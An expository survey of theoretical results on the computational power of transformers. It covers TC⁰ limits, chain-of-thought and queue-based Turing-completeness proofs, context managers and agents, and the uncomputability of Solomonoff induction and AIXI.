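In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on their earlier result that a transformer with logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers immediately. This is because majority gates can add or average a long list of numbers in a fixed depth, and a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed number of such operations.

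TC⁰ includes some problems that no finite automaton can solve. To check whether a string has as many a's as b's, one attention operation can give every a the value 1 and every b the value −1, and weight all positions equally. The average is zero exactly when the numbers match. But with a fixed number of bits, a nonzero average can become too small to distinguish from zero as strings get longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that with constant precision, a single pass solves only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. No family of AC⁰ circuits can determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even for strings of every length.

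There are also problems that a finite automaton solves easily and a single pass probably can't. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and we get a long list of instructions for rearranging them. An automaton with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can follow the instructions one at a time. To work in parallel, we could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand instructions would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty, but the number of layers doesn't grow. Nobody knows a way to do this in TC⁰. If there were one, TC⁰ would contain everything that circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates can do, and most complexity theorists doubt that. (With four cups or fewer, there are shortcuts.)

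Theorists also believe that TC⁰ excludes the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. These beliefs are unproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still open whether TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of polynomial-time problems.

Li and colleagues tested the cup problem by training small transformers on it. Without a chain of thought, the models were right about 20% of the time in most settings, no better than guessing one of five cups. Models that wrote down the order after each instruction did well. Other models were trained with these intermediate orders as extra labels but couldn't read them back, and they did little better than guessing. The benefit therefore seems to come from reading the results back, not just from more informative training data.

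### A Turing machine in a chain of thought

Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic published the basic method in 2021. Each token the transformer writes records one step of a Turing machine: the symbol written, the move and the new state. These records are enough to work out what is on any square of the tape, even though no token contains the whole tape.

For example, we can alter the machine that adds one to a binary number so that it keeps counting. After each addition it enters a "return" state, moves back to the right-hand end and starts again. The input is 1011, on squares 1 to 4, and the machine starts on square 4. The tokens don't include the machine's current square, but the transformer can compute it. The first six tokens are as follows.

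| Token | Square | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | left | carry |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | left | carry |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | right | return |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | right | return |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | right | return |
| 6 | 5 | blank | left | carry |

To write token 7, the transformer needs three results:

1. **The machine's position.** Attention combines the moves so far, counting right as +1 and left as −1. Three moves each way cancel out, so the machine is back on square 4.
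2. **The symbol on that square.** Attention finds the latest token that wrote on square 4. Tokens 1 and 5 both did, so it takes the 0 from token 5. If no token had written there, it would take the fourth symbol of the input.
3. **The next step.** The feed-forward network contains the machine's table. In state "carry", reading 0, the machine writes 1, moves right and enters "return". This is token 7, and the tape now contains 1101.

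Attention averages numbers instead of adding them, so it gives the position divided by the number of tokens. Square 4 may therefore appear as 4/5 at one token and as 4/7 at another. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this mismatch by pairing each fraction with 1 divided by the number of tokens. The resulting pairs, (4/5, 1/5) and (4/7, 1/7), differ in length but both point in the direction of (4, 1). Layer normalisation, which transformers already contain, rescales vectors to a standard length and so makes the two pairs identical. A query for square 4 then matches only the tokens that record a write to square 4, and a further term in the attention score favours the latest of them.

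Pérez and colleagues avoided the problem by including each position's number i, 1/i and 1/i² in the input. Merrill and Sabharwal don't need these inputs, but they make two smaller changes to the standard design: a position can't attend to itself, and normalisation can apply to a chosen part of a vector.

This construction stores the tape in the text, so each number inside the model only has to be precise enough to identify a position. For a tape of a million squares, that takes a small multiple of 20 bits, compared with two million bits in Siegelmann and Sontag's encoding.

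Writing a token also takes a result from the last layer back to the first, so the model can use all its layers again to work on it. Li and colleagues use this to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote only a row of dots before answering did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave the model more tokens but carried no intermediate result.

### What each number of tokens buys

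Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with hard attention and logarithmic precision can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. They also proved that a Turing machine can simulate such a transformer in roughly t² + n² steps, where t is the number of tokens the transformer writes and n is the input length.

| Tokens written | Enough for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | some problems in TC⁰ | TC⁰ |
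| About log n | no known important gain | problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About n | every finite automaton and every linear-time Turing machine | roughly quadratic time and linear memory |
| Polynomial in n | all of P | P |
| Unlimited | every computable function | the computable functions |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds so little because there are few possible chains. With two possible tokens, a chain of length 20 can take about a million forms. For an input of a million tokens, a circuit can check all of these in parallel and select the one in which every token is what the model would have written. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that such short chains don't take a transformer beyond TC⁰ if it stores numbers in a fixed-point format.

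Li and colleagues also found that with polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P/poly. This class is larger than P because they allow a different transformer for each input length. They encode a circuit in the vectors that mark positions, and each token in the chain of thought is the value of one gate. These vectors can contain uncomputable advice, just as Siegelmann and Sontag's real-number weights can.

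In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that transformers can always solve more problems if given enough extra tokens. For any reasonable number of tokens r(n) that is at least n, and any ε above zero, some problem can be solved with about r(n)¹⁺ᵋ tokens but not with about r(n). For example, transformers can solve more problems with n¹·⁰¹ tokens than with n. Unlike the claims about what lies outside TC⁰, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

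The known simulations, together with a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems in more time, show only that transformers can solve more problems with about n⁹ tokens than with n. Le and colleagues sharpened this result by padding the input with meaningless asterisks. Padding an input of length n to length n² makes a chain of n² tokens only as long as the input. If a slight increase in tokens never helped, repeated padding would show that a large increase didn't help either, which contradicts the n⁹ result.

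### A window that grows with the memory used

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer has a fixed number of weights, but its precision grows and its context window has to hold every step of the calculation. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) proved that the precision can stay fixed too, and that the window has to grow only with the memory the Turing machine uses.

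Their transformer uses its context window as a queue. Each token holds a tape symbol and a state of the Turing machine, and every new token pushes the oldest one out. For each new token, attention reads the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest, and the feed-forward network applies the machine's rule. The tape circulates through the window, and one step of the machine may take a full circuit.

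A calculation with t steps on s squares therefore takes about t × s tokens. A million steps on a thousand squares could take about a billion tokens, but a window of about a thousand tokens would be enough. For the same calculation, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would take about a million tokens and need a window of about a million.

Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate Li and Wang's transformer by storing only the tokens in the window and recalculating everything else. If the window is at least as long as the input, the transformer therefore solves exactly the same problems as a Turing machine whose memory grows at the same rate as the window. A window of polynomial length is enough for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates around a warehouse. Solving it may take exponentially many steps, but a solver can reuse the same memory throughout.

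The vectors that mark positions do change with the window's length, because they must single out the oldest token in the window. Li and Wang's follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), which saves tokens by using several queues, classes these vectors as part of the architecture because training doesn't set them. That is reasonable, since a simple formula gives the vectors for every length. But because the vectors change, the theorem covers a scaling family, and some critics object that a growing series of models is not one machine.

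### Softmax attention and low precision

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for a softmax transformer with a fixed number of weights. Softmax makes it hard to pick out the last token that wrote on a given square of the tape, so the transformer in the proof simulates a counter machine instead of a Turing machine. A counter machine has a few whole numbers in place of a tape. It can only change them by fixed amounts and compare them with zero, but such machines can still compute every computable function.

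Each token records the rule that the machine has just applied, so the value of a counter depends only on how often each token occurs. For example, to check whether a string has an even number of a's, the machine sets a counter to the number of a's and repeatedly subtracts 2. If there are six a's, three subtraction tokens bring the counter to 6 − 2 × 3 = 0, and the model accepts. If there are five, the third subtraction takes the counter from 1 to −1, no rule applies, and the model rejects.

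Counting ignores order, so this method can't recognise palindromes. Jiang and colleagues proved that it works for all inputs once they add a fixed rule for which earlier positions each position counts.

Simulating a Turing machine this way is slow, because a counter machine has to represent a whole tape by a few enormous numbers, which it can change only by small amounts. The number of tokens can therefore grow exponentially with the Turing machine's running time, as Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. The proof answers the question of principle, but the method is impractical.

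Brösamle and Eckstein keep softmax and low precision, and let the number of layers and the length of the vectors grow with the logarithm of the running time. Their model writes each position in binary across several entries of a vector, so a million positions need 20 entries. It uses binary search to find the last write to a square, so longer calculations need more layers. The entries should always be −1, 0 or 1, but softmax and rounding introduce small errors. An extra feed-forward network corrects any entry that is within 1/4 of its proper value. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

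They also study summarised chain of thought, in which the model occasionally writes a summary and continues from that alone. The summary lists the tape's contents, the machine's state and its position on the tape. If the model simulates about as many steps between summaries as a summary has tokens, the context window only has to grow with the memory the machine uses, and the total number of tokens stays proportional to the running time. A million steps on a thousand squares would then take millions of tokens, compared with a billion under Li and Wang's method. Yang and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2025, using hard attention and growing precision.

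The table compares the assumptions of each proof for a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s squares. It omits constant factors, and most of the growth rates come from Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison.

| Proof | Attention | Bits per number | Rest of the model | Tokens | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | hard | log t | fixed size; separate part for reading the input; extra position data | t | t |
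| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | log t | fixed size; altered masking and normalisation | t | t |
| Li and colleagues | softmax that rounding makes hard | fixed | vectors of length log t; position vectors that encode a circuit | t log t | t log t |
| Li and Wang | hard | fixed | fixed size; position vectors that depend on s | t × s | s |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | t | fixed size; special rule for relative positions | exponential in t | exponential in t |
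| Brösamle and Eckstein, full chain | softmax | log log t | layers and vectors grow with log t | t | t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | softmax | log log s | layers and vectors grow with log s | t | s |

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

In these constructions, people choose the weights to suit a particular Turing machine. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the TC⁰ limit, by contrast, holds for every choice of weights, so it also holds for those that training produces.

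Jiang and colleagues partly close this gap. They prove that an idealised learner, given all inputs up to some sufficient length, will find a transformer that is correct at every length. But this learner searches for the simplest transformer that fits the data, whereas real training makes small adjustments to the weights and may produce a different transformer.

They also trained small transformers on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising prime numbers, with inputs of up to 100 symbols. When the numbers were written as rows of strokes, the models were at least 99.7% accurate on inputs of 101 to 300 symbols. When the numbers were in binary, accuracy was 100% with the special rule for positions and below 1% without it. These results fit the theory well, although the rule came from the proof and ordinary models don't use it.

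Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles with a standard backtracking search. With six layers, models that wrote summaries learned the procedure, but models that kept the full chain did badly when chains approached 16,000 tokens. Increasing the layers to eight fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This favours their theorem, in which longer chains require a larger model, over proofs in which longer chains require more precision. A larger model with summaries was trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take one to nine million tokens each.

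Even so, Brösamle and Eckstein warn against treating such theorems as predictions about training. They also proved that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton without a chain of thought if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, yet transformers are hard to train on tasks of this kind.

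## Proofs about one fixed model and the software around it

The transformers in these proofs get longer windows, more precise numbers or more layers as their inputs grow. But developers of the language models that people use fix each model's weights, its precision and the largest number of tokens it can read at once, and the same model then has to handle whatever its users send. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that most published proofs that "transformers are Turing-complete" therefore prove a different claim. Their paper was prompted by a 2024 blog post in which Hessameddin Akhlaghpour made a similar complaint.

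### One system or a series of systems

A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every computable function, the class contains a single system that computes it on inputs of every length. For example, the three-line machine adds one to a binary number of any length. Cui and colleagues call a single model and its software a fixed system if neither changes. A scaling family is a series of models in which longer inputs get a larger model, a longer window or more precise numbers.

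They compare scaling families to families of circuits, which need a separate circuit for each input length. In 1972 John Savage showed that if a Turing machine decides a yes-or-no problem in T(n) steps, then for each input length n, a circuit with at most about T(n)² gates decides it for inputs of that length. This result shows how large the circuits have to be, but it doesn't make any one circuit Turing-complete. Similarly, a proof that a larger transformer can handle a longer calculation shows how large the transformer has to be, without making any one transformer Turing-complete.

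The comparison fits some proofs better than others. The transformers of Li, Liu and colleagues encode a different circuit for each input length, and these circuits need not follow any computable pattern. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer has the same weights at every length, and only its context window and the precision of its numbers grow. A single program could run it on inputs of any length, adding precision and window space as needed, much as a Turing machine uses more tape. So their proof describes one machine, if the window counts as tape. Cui and colleagues are still right about deployed models, since nobody lengthens a model's window or increases its precision during a conversation.

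### What the software remembers

A model with a fixed window can still work on a longer text if other software chooses which part it reads. Cui and colleagues describe such a system as a triple (T, D, C):

- T is the model. It takes the tokens in a window of length N and gives a probability for each possible next token.
- D is the decoding rule, which picks one token, for example the most probable.
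- C is the context manager. It stores a string of any length and decides which tokens go into the window.

At each step, C fills the window from the stored string, T and D produce a token, and C uses that token to update the string. There are only finitely many ways to fill a window, so a finite table could do everything T and D do together. Any unlimited memory has to come from C. To prevent C from doing the whole computation itself, the proofs limit it to a fixed amount of memory besides the stored string and to simple operations, such as taking tokens from the front of the string and adding them at the end.

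One common kind of context manager summarises earlier text, and coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have a command for this. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary, and the manager replaces the summarised text with it. The manager then fills the rest of the window with the next part of the input. Everything the system retains from earlier input must therefore fit in the window, so the system is no more powerful than a finite automaton.

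Such a system can't correctly test strings of every length for equality. As with the on/off neurons that had to match a's with b's, there must be two different strings, x and y, slightly longer than the window, that leave the system in the same condition. It then gives the same answer to x#x and y#x, where # separates the two strings, and one of those answers is wrong. Similar arguments show that it can't recognise all palindromes or check all additions.

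The argument guarantees a mistake only when the strings are about as long as the window, which may be a million tokens. It also assumes that the system never goes back to the original text. Coding assistants can usually call tools as well as summarise, and the theorem doesn't cover tool use. The theorem is consistent with Brösamle and Eckstein's proof that a transformer with summaries can simulate any Turing machine, because the window in their proof grows with the tape.

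### A string that goes round in a circle

Another context manager treats the stored string as a queue. The model reads the first N tokens and produces one new token. The manager adds that token to the end of the string and then deletes the first one. Cui and colleagues prove that such a system is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine with linear memory, meaning one whose tape is at most a fixed multiple of the input's length.

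Each step removes one token and adds one, so the string stays the same length. A Turing machine can therefore simulate the system in linear memory by storing the string and computing each new token with a fixed amount of extra tape. Some computable problems need more memory than that, so the system can't solve them.

To see why the system can do as much as a linear-memory machine, we can use the string as the tape. This construction comes from Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, and it needs a window of only two tokens. Suppose that the tape contains a, b, c and d, and a capital letter marks the machine's position. Three rules are enough to move the machine one square to the left:

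- If both letters in the window are small, append the first one unchanged.
- If a capital comes second, append the first letter as a capital.
- If a capital comes first, append it as a small letter.

| Step | Stored string | Window | Appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b C d | a b | a |
| 2 | b C d a | b C | B |
| 3 | C d a B | C d | c |
| 4 | d a B c | d a | d |

After the fourth step the string is a B c d, so the machine has moved from c to b.

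Moving right is much harder. The system rewrites d when the window contains d and a, and neither letter indicates that the machine is on c. Information can only pass leftwards round the circle. If the same three rules keep running, the capital reaches d after nine steps, but by then nothing in the string records that the machine started on c, so no rule can stop the capital there. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this with a marker that stays at the starting point and two signals that circle at different speeds, which they compare to the second and minute hands of a clock. In the full construction, a move left takes 2n steps on a string of length n, and a move right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With a thousand tokens, a move left takes 2,000 steps and a move right takes almost a billion.

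The string still can't grow, but a Turing machine sometimes needs more tape than it started with. Schuurmans and colleagues therefore let the model produce two tokens in a few situations, which is enough for full Turing power. When the machine reaches the symbol that marks the end of the tape, the model appends a blank square and a new end marker, so the string gets longer by one.

| What the context manager does | Power of a fixed system |
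|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | at most a finite automaton |
| Moves along a queue, adding one token per step | a Turing machine with linear memory |
| Moves along a queue, adding one or two tokens per step | a Turing machine |
| Reads and writes an unlimited memory | a Turing machine |

The model's part in this is very small. Schuurmans and colleagues point out that a 4-gram model, an old kind of language model that chooses each token by looking up the previous three in a table, could do it. The queue also differs from how language models normally produce text, where each new token comes directly after the tokens the model has just read, and the oldest text drops out once the window is full. With a deterministic decoding rule, such a system must eventually return to an earlier window and repeat itself.

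### Checking a real model rule by rule

These proofs show that a suitable model exists. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, asked whether an existing model would be sufficient. He used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and did not change its weights. He stored named values outside the model, where the software could read and change them.

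The system simulates a universal Turing machine that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009, which has only 15 states and two symbols. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. In state A, for instance, the machine leaves the symbol as it is and moves right, then enters state B if the symbol was 0 and stays in state A if it was 1. At each step the software does four things:

1. It fetches the prompt for the current state.
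2. It inserts the symbol from the machine's current square.
3. It sends the result to the model.
4. It reads the model's reply for the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, and updates the store.

Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 different cases. Schuurmans tested the model on all 29, and it gave the right output each time. Getting this result took some work, because other models failed and this one could follow "if … then" but could not reliably follow "if … then … else".

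Schuurmans limited the software to operations that a finite automaton can do, such as matching patterns in text, so that the universality would not simply come from the software. Schuurmans and colleagues later called this pattern matching a weakness because it does some of the computing, and they replaced it with their queue. They translated the same universal machine into 2,027 rules for rewriting pairs of symbols from an alphabet of 262. Each symbol combines the contents of a square with an optional state and signal. Most of the rules handle the signals that move the machine right, and only 16 produce two symbols.

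They then tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. Its prompt contained the full list of rules, followed by the two symbols in the window. The researchers always took the most probable token and fixed all random seeds. After some experimentation, they found a prompt that got the model to apply all 2,027 rules correctly.

A finite check can support a claim about infinitely many inputs here because the model never reads the whole string. At each step it gets the same list of rules and one of 2,027 pairs. If it always gives the same output for the same pair, and all 2,027 outputs are right, then every step of any calculation is right. Such a check is much stronger evidence than a high score on a sample of long calculations.

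The condition that the model always gives the same output matters because a single move to the right on a thousand-token string takes almost a billion steps. If the service running the model gave a wrong output once in a million steps, we would expect about a thousand errors during that move. The check also doesn't establish that the model could carry out an algorithm that someone describes to it in the ordinary way, because the model's task was to find the matching line in a list and copy what came after it.

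### Universality without training

Schuurmans and colleagues ended their paper by conjecturing that a language model is almost certain to be a universal computer before any training. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested this idea in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They first reduced the list to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols and confirmed that Llama 4, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, applies all of them when given a suitable prompt. They found that prompt with an automated search that tried different versions, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback.

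Lewandowski and colleagues then replaced Llama with networks that had fixed random weights. These networks couldn't follow a prompt in English, so the researchers trained a codebook made of two small networks, one to translate the 249 symbols into inputs for the random network and another to translate its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, which depended on the design, several kinds of network, including recurrent and attention-based ones, applied all 1,857 rules. The researchers conclude that training makes a model "programmable", so that people can use its ability to compute through ordinary language, but doesn't create that ability.

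The second half of that conclusion seems right, but the random network deserves less credit than the experiment suggests. The researchers trained the codebook on the list of rules, so the codebook may contain much of the information the system needs about them. The result is better evidence that universality is easy to achieve. If a network with random weights has it, universality can't explain why a trained model is more useful than an untrained one.

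Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that the failures of language models at planning or logic in experiments can't be due to inherent computational limits, because some prompt exists for every computable task. Their theorem guarantees such a prompt only for a system with the queue, the two-token rule and unlimited time. In most cases the prompt would be a long code for the universal machine, which users wouldn't think to write. When a model fails to plan in an ordinary chat with an ordinary context window, a limit of that system may well be the cause.

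### Rounding and averaging in a single long text

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that, without a context manager, a fixed-precision model can't do even arithmetic in general, however long its context window and chain of thought. Their transformer uses softmax attention and marks distances between tokens with sines and cosines, as many current models do.

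The proof works for any task in which repeating part of the input always changes the answer. An example is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, where each extra "+ 1" gives a different total. It has three parts:

1. Because of rounding, the sines and cosines repeat exactly after some number of positions, C. Positions far enough apart become indistinguishable.
2. Suppose that the input already contains a huge number of copies of "+ 1", and we add C more. The new copies have the same attention scores as many old ones. If those scores are low, their exponentials round to zero and the new copies contribute nothing. If they aren't, there are so many of them that the sum by which softmax divides exceeds the largest number the model can store. Every weight then becomes zero, with the new copies or without them.
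3. Either way, the new copies change nothing in the first layer, and so nothing in the second or any later layer. The model writes the same next token for both inputs, then the same token after that, and so on through the whole chain of thought. It ends with the same total for two different sums.

With four decimal places, the proof guarantees a wrong answer only after more than 100 million copies of "+ 1" for each layer, although a model may fail much sooner. The proof also assumes that numbers are rounded to a fixed number of decimal places. The floating-point numbers in real chips round differently, so the proof would need some changes to cover them.

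More precise numbers remove this problem but not the dilution of softmax attention in long texts, because the scores in a fixed model can't grow beyond a certain size. Qiao and colleagues prove that in a model with L layers, changing one token (other than the last) in a text of length n changes the output scores by at most

constant × (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

where ln is the natural logarithm and the constant depends only on the model. With three layers, the bound is 250 times smaller for a million tokens than for a thousand. They also construct models whose outputs change by about this much, so nobody can improve the bound except for the constant.

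In a sum of any length, changing one digit can change the answer. Suppose the score of the token the model chooses must beat every other score by some fixed margin. Take two long sums that differ in one digit and have different answers. At some point the model has to write different tokens for them. Up to that point the two texts differ in only one place, so the scores are almost the same, and two different tokens can't both win by the full margin. Therefore, no fixed model of this kind can do arithmetic at every length, even with unlimited precision.

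This result matters when software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, because nearly equal scores then cause frequent mistakes. If the software always picks the token with the highest score, any lead is enough and the argument fails. For that case, Qiao and colleagues have a weaker theorem about training. It assumes that training is random, with the resulting weights distributed smoothly over the real numbers, and that only a limited number of chains of thought are acceptable for each input. Training then has probability zero of producing a model that does arithmetic correctly at every length. Such a model could still exist, just as a number picked at random from 0 to 1 could be exactly 1/2, although the probability is zero. The theorem doesn't apply to real computers, where each weight has only finitely many possible values. It is still unknown whether a transformer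 of this type with unlimited precision can be Turing-complete without such conditions.

### The same transformers with a memory

Qiao and colleagues also prove that fixed-precision transformers become Turing-complete as parts of an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly and stores the results. In their agent, each cycle carries out one step of a Turing machine:

1. One transformer checks whether the calculation has finished.
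2. If it hasn't, a tool cuts out the part of the memory around the machine's current square.
3. A second transformer turns this short segment into the next one, with the new symbol, state and position.
4. Another tool puts the new segment back into the memory.

The tools only find, cut, replace and delete text, and they are the same for every Turing machine. The precision depends on the machine's number of states but not on the length of the input. A calculation of t steps takes at most t + 1 cycles, so this agent is far more efficient than the queue. One transformer can also do both jobs if a special symbol in its input indicates which one to do.

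The agent can therefore do arithmetic on numbers of any length, although neither of its transformers could do so alone. The second transformer never has to find one digit among a million, because a tool has already found it. Qiao and colleagues found in experiments that a similar loop also helped language models with long sums.

### Theorems that seem to disagree

Some of these theorems show that fixed transformers can't do arithmetic, and others show that they can compute any computable function. The results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions. In the table, "everything" means every computable function.

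| Proof | What the transformer can attend to | Precision | Further assumptions | What it can compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | the whole text | grows with length | hard attention | everything |
| Jiang and colleagues | the whole text | grows with length | softmax; special rule for positions | everything |
| Li and Wang | a window that grows with memory | fixed | hard attention; new position vectors for each window length | everything |
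| Qiao and colleagues, single model | the whole text | fixed | softmax; position code that repeats | not arithmetic at every length |
| Qiao and colleagues, confident model | the whole text | unlimited | softmax; fixed margin between scores | not arithmetic at every length |
| Cui and colleagues, queue | a fixed window | fixed | one token per step | whatever fits in linear memory |
| Qiao and colleagues, agent | a memory outside the model | fixed | tools that find and replace text | everything |

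Merrill and Sabharwal use hard attention, so single tokens don't fade. Li and Wang's new position vectors keep positions distinguishable even at fixed precision. The results of Qiao and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues come closest to a real conflict, because both use softmax. But Jiang and colleagues choose the weights by hand and don't require any margin. Their transformer works by counting tokens, and since attention takes averages, a difference of one in a count becomes a difference of about 1/n in a text of length n. This is enough to pick the right token with exact arithmetic, but it falls below any fixed margin as n grows.

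The queue can add and compare long numbers with a fixed-precision transformer because the transformer only ever reads a few tokens. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's proof that a fixed language model is a finite automaton doesn't contradict any of the positive results, because it leaves out external memory.

### Credit for the computing

Cui and colleagues note that if the context manager can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model is. This would hold even if the model only printed the same word forever, since the manager could run the programs without it. A chatbot with access to Python is therefore Turing-complete because Python is.

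The same goes for the systems that avoid such tools. A table with 29 entries could replace the model in Schuurmans's system, and one with 2,027 entries could replace the model in the queue. Limiting the other software to finite-state operations helps less than it seems to, because a Turing machine is a finite table connected to an unlimited memory. Without that memory, only a finite automaton is left. Similarly, engineers can build any digital circuit from copies of one type of logic gate, which follows four rules, but the gate itself isn't considered a universal computer.

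The model contributes by turning a user's request into a program that Python can run. Turing's clerk has a similar ability. A table could replace the clerk in any one calculation, but the clerk can also read instructions for a new calculation and start on it straight away. Models differ greatly in how often they write the right program, and this ability is most of what the model contributes. Turing-completeness doesn't measure it, because a system with Python is Turing-complete whether its model is brilliant or useless.

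Python's memory is unlimited only in theory. Strictly speaking, a computer with a ten-terabyte disk is a finite automaton too. The proofs about external memory assume that someone adds another disk whenever the program runs out of space. This is still a useful idealisation, because adding a disk does not change the model or the software, whereas a longer context window requires the model to handle distances between tokens that may never have come up in its training.

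## Proofs that some learning goals are uncomputable

A clerk could carry out the training of a language model by rote, so learning is a computation too. There may therefore be things no program can learn, even with unlimited time and examples. The halting theorem doesn't settle this directly, because it is about procedures that give one answer and stop, whereas a learner can keep revising its answer as long as new examples arrive.

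### Guesses that settle down

Gold and Putnam independently studied this weaker kind of computation in 1965. For example, the machine named after them first outputs that a program never halts, then changes its answer if the program halts. A function f is limit-computable if there is a program φ that always halts and, given an input x and a number k, returns a guess φ(x, k) for the value of f(x). As k grows, the guesses for each x must change only finitely often and end at f(x). If the values of f are real numbers, the guesses only have to converge to f(x).

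For the halting problem, φ(x, k) is the machine's guess after running program x for k steps. No algorithm can tell for every program whether a guess of "never halts" is final, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

Some questions can't be answered even by a program that may revise its guesses, as long as it eventually settles on the right answer. One is Turing's question of whether a given machine will print digits forever. We could guess "yes" whenever a new digit appears and "no" after a long time without one, but for some machines we would keep switching. Every other guessing program also fails on some machine.

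### Solomonoff prediction

Theories of ideal learning make heavy use of limit computation. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known one in 1964. To predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, his method considers every program that could have produced the string so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. Suppose we feed a universal machine random bits as its program. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x:

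M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over the programs p whose output begins with x

A ten-bit program adds 1/1,024 to the sum M(x), and a twenty-bit program adds about a millionth. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. If a computable process generates the data, possibly with some randomness, these predictions converge to the correct probabilities. If a predictor that knew the process would make E errors, Solomonoff's predictor is expected to make at most about E plus a multiple of √E.

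No program can compute M. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short diagonal proof. If a program could compute M, we could use it to write a sequence digit by digit, writing 0 whenever M gives 1 a probability above one half, given the digits so far, and writing 1 otherwise. Each digit would then have a probability of at most one half given the digits before it, so M would give the first t digits a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. But a program produces this sequence, and if that program is 500 bits long, M must give every initial part of the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. These bounds contradict each other when t is greater than 500.

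The same argument applies to any predictor that is a program, including a trained neural network with a fixed rule for choosing its answer. Some computable sequence makes it wrong every time. Generating that sequence requires running the predictor at each step and then doing a little more computation. Few things we want to predict depend on our own predictions in this way, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

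We can still approximate M from below. We run all programs side by side and add a program's weight once its output begins with x. The total only rises towards M(x), but we can't tell how far below M(x) it still is. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so it may rise and fall before it settles. Leike and Hutter compare limit computation to an "anytime algorithm", which gives a preliminary answer whenever we stop it.

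### AIXI

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action in 2000. His theoretical agent, AIXI, repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a program can approximate from below in the way just described, gives each one a positive initial weight, and updates the weights based on what it has seen. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less.

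Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no version of this agent is computable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's choices. We could then build an environment that runs this program and gives no reward while the agent's actions match the program's. After the first mismatch, it gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. AIXI matches the program by assumption, so it learns that its behaviour brings no reward, and the total reward it expects falls towards zero. But this environment has a fixed weight w in AIXI's calculations, so departing from the program is always worth at least w, on a scale where the highest possible value is 1. Once the expected reward falls below w, AIXI should depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices.

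AIXI as Hutter usually defined it is not even limit-computable, at least for some choices of universal machine. One obstacle is that when two actions are equally good, our estimates of their values may keep changing order for ever, so we never settle on one. Accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best removes this obstacle. A second obstacle is that the usual definition counts rewards only in futures that continue for ever, and deciding whether a simulated environment continues for ever is as hard as Turing's question about printing digits.

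The definition can also lead the agent to choose a smaller reward over a larger one. If one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives a reward of 0.01 and then zero reward forever, the agent takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter change the definition so that all rewards count, which corrects this behaviour and makes a near-optimal agent limit-computable.

| What we want to compute | How far a program can get |
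|---|---|
| M(x) | approach it from below |
| Solomonoff's prediction of the next digit | compute it in the limit |
| The same prediction, ignoring programs that stop printing | not even in the limit, for some universal machines |
| AIXI as usually defined, with no end date | not even in the limit, for some universal machines |
| Near-optimal AIXI, counting all rewards | compute it in the limit |
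| A near-optimal agent for one known, computable environment that never ends | compute it outright |

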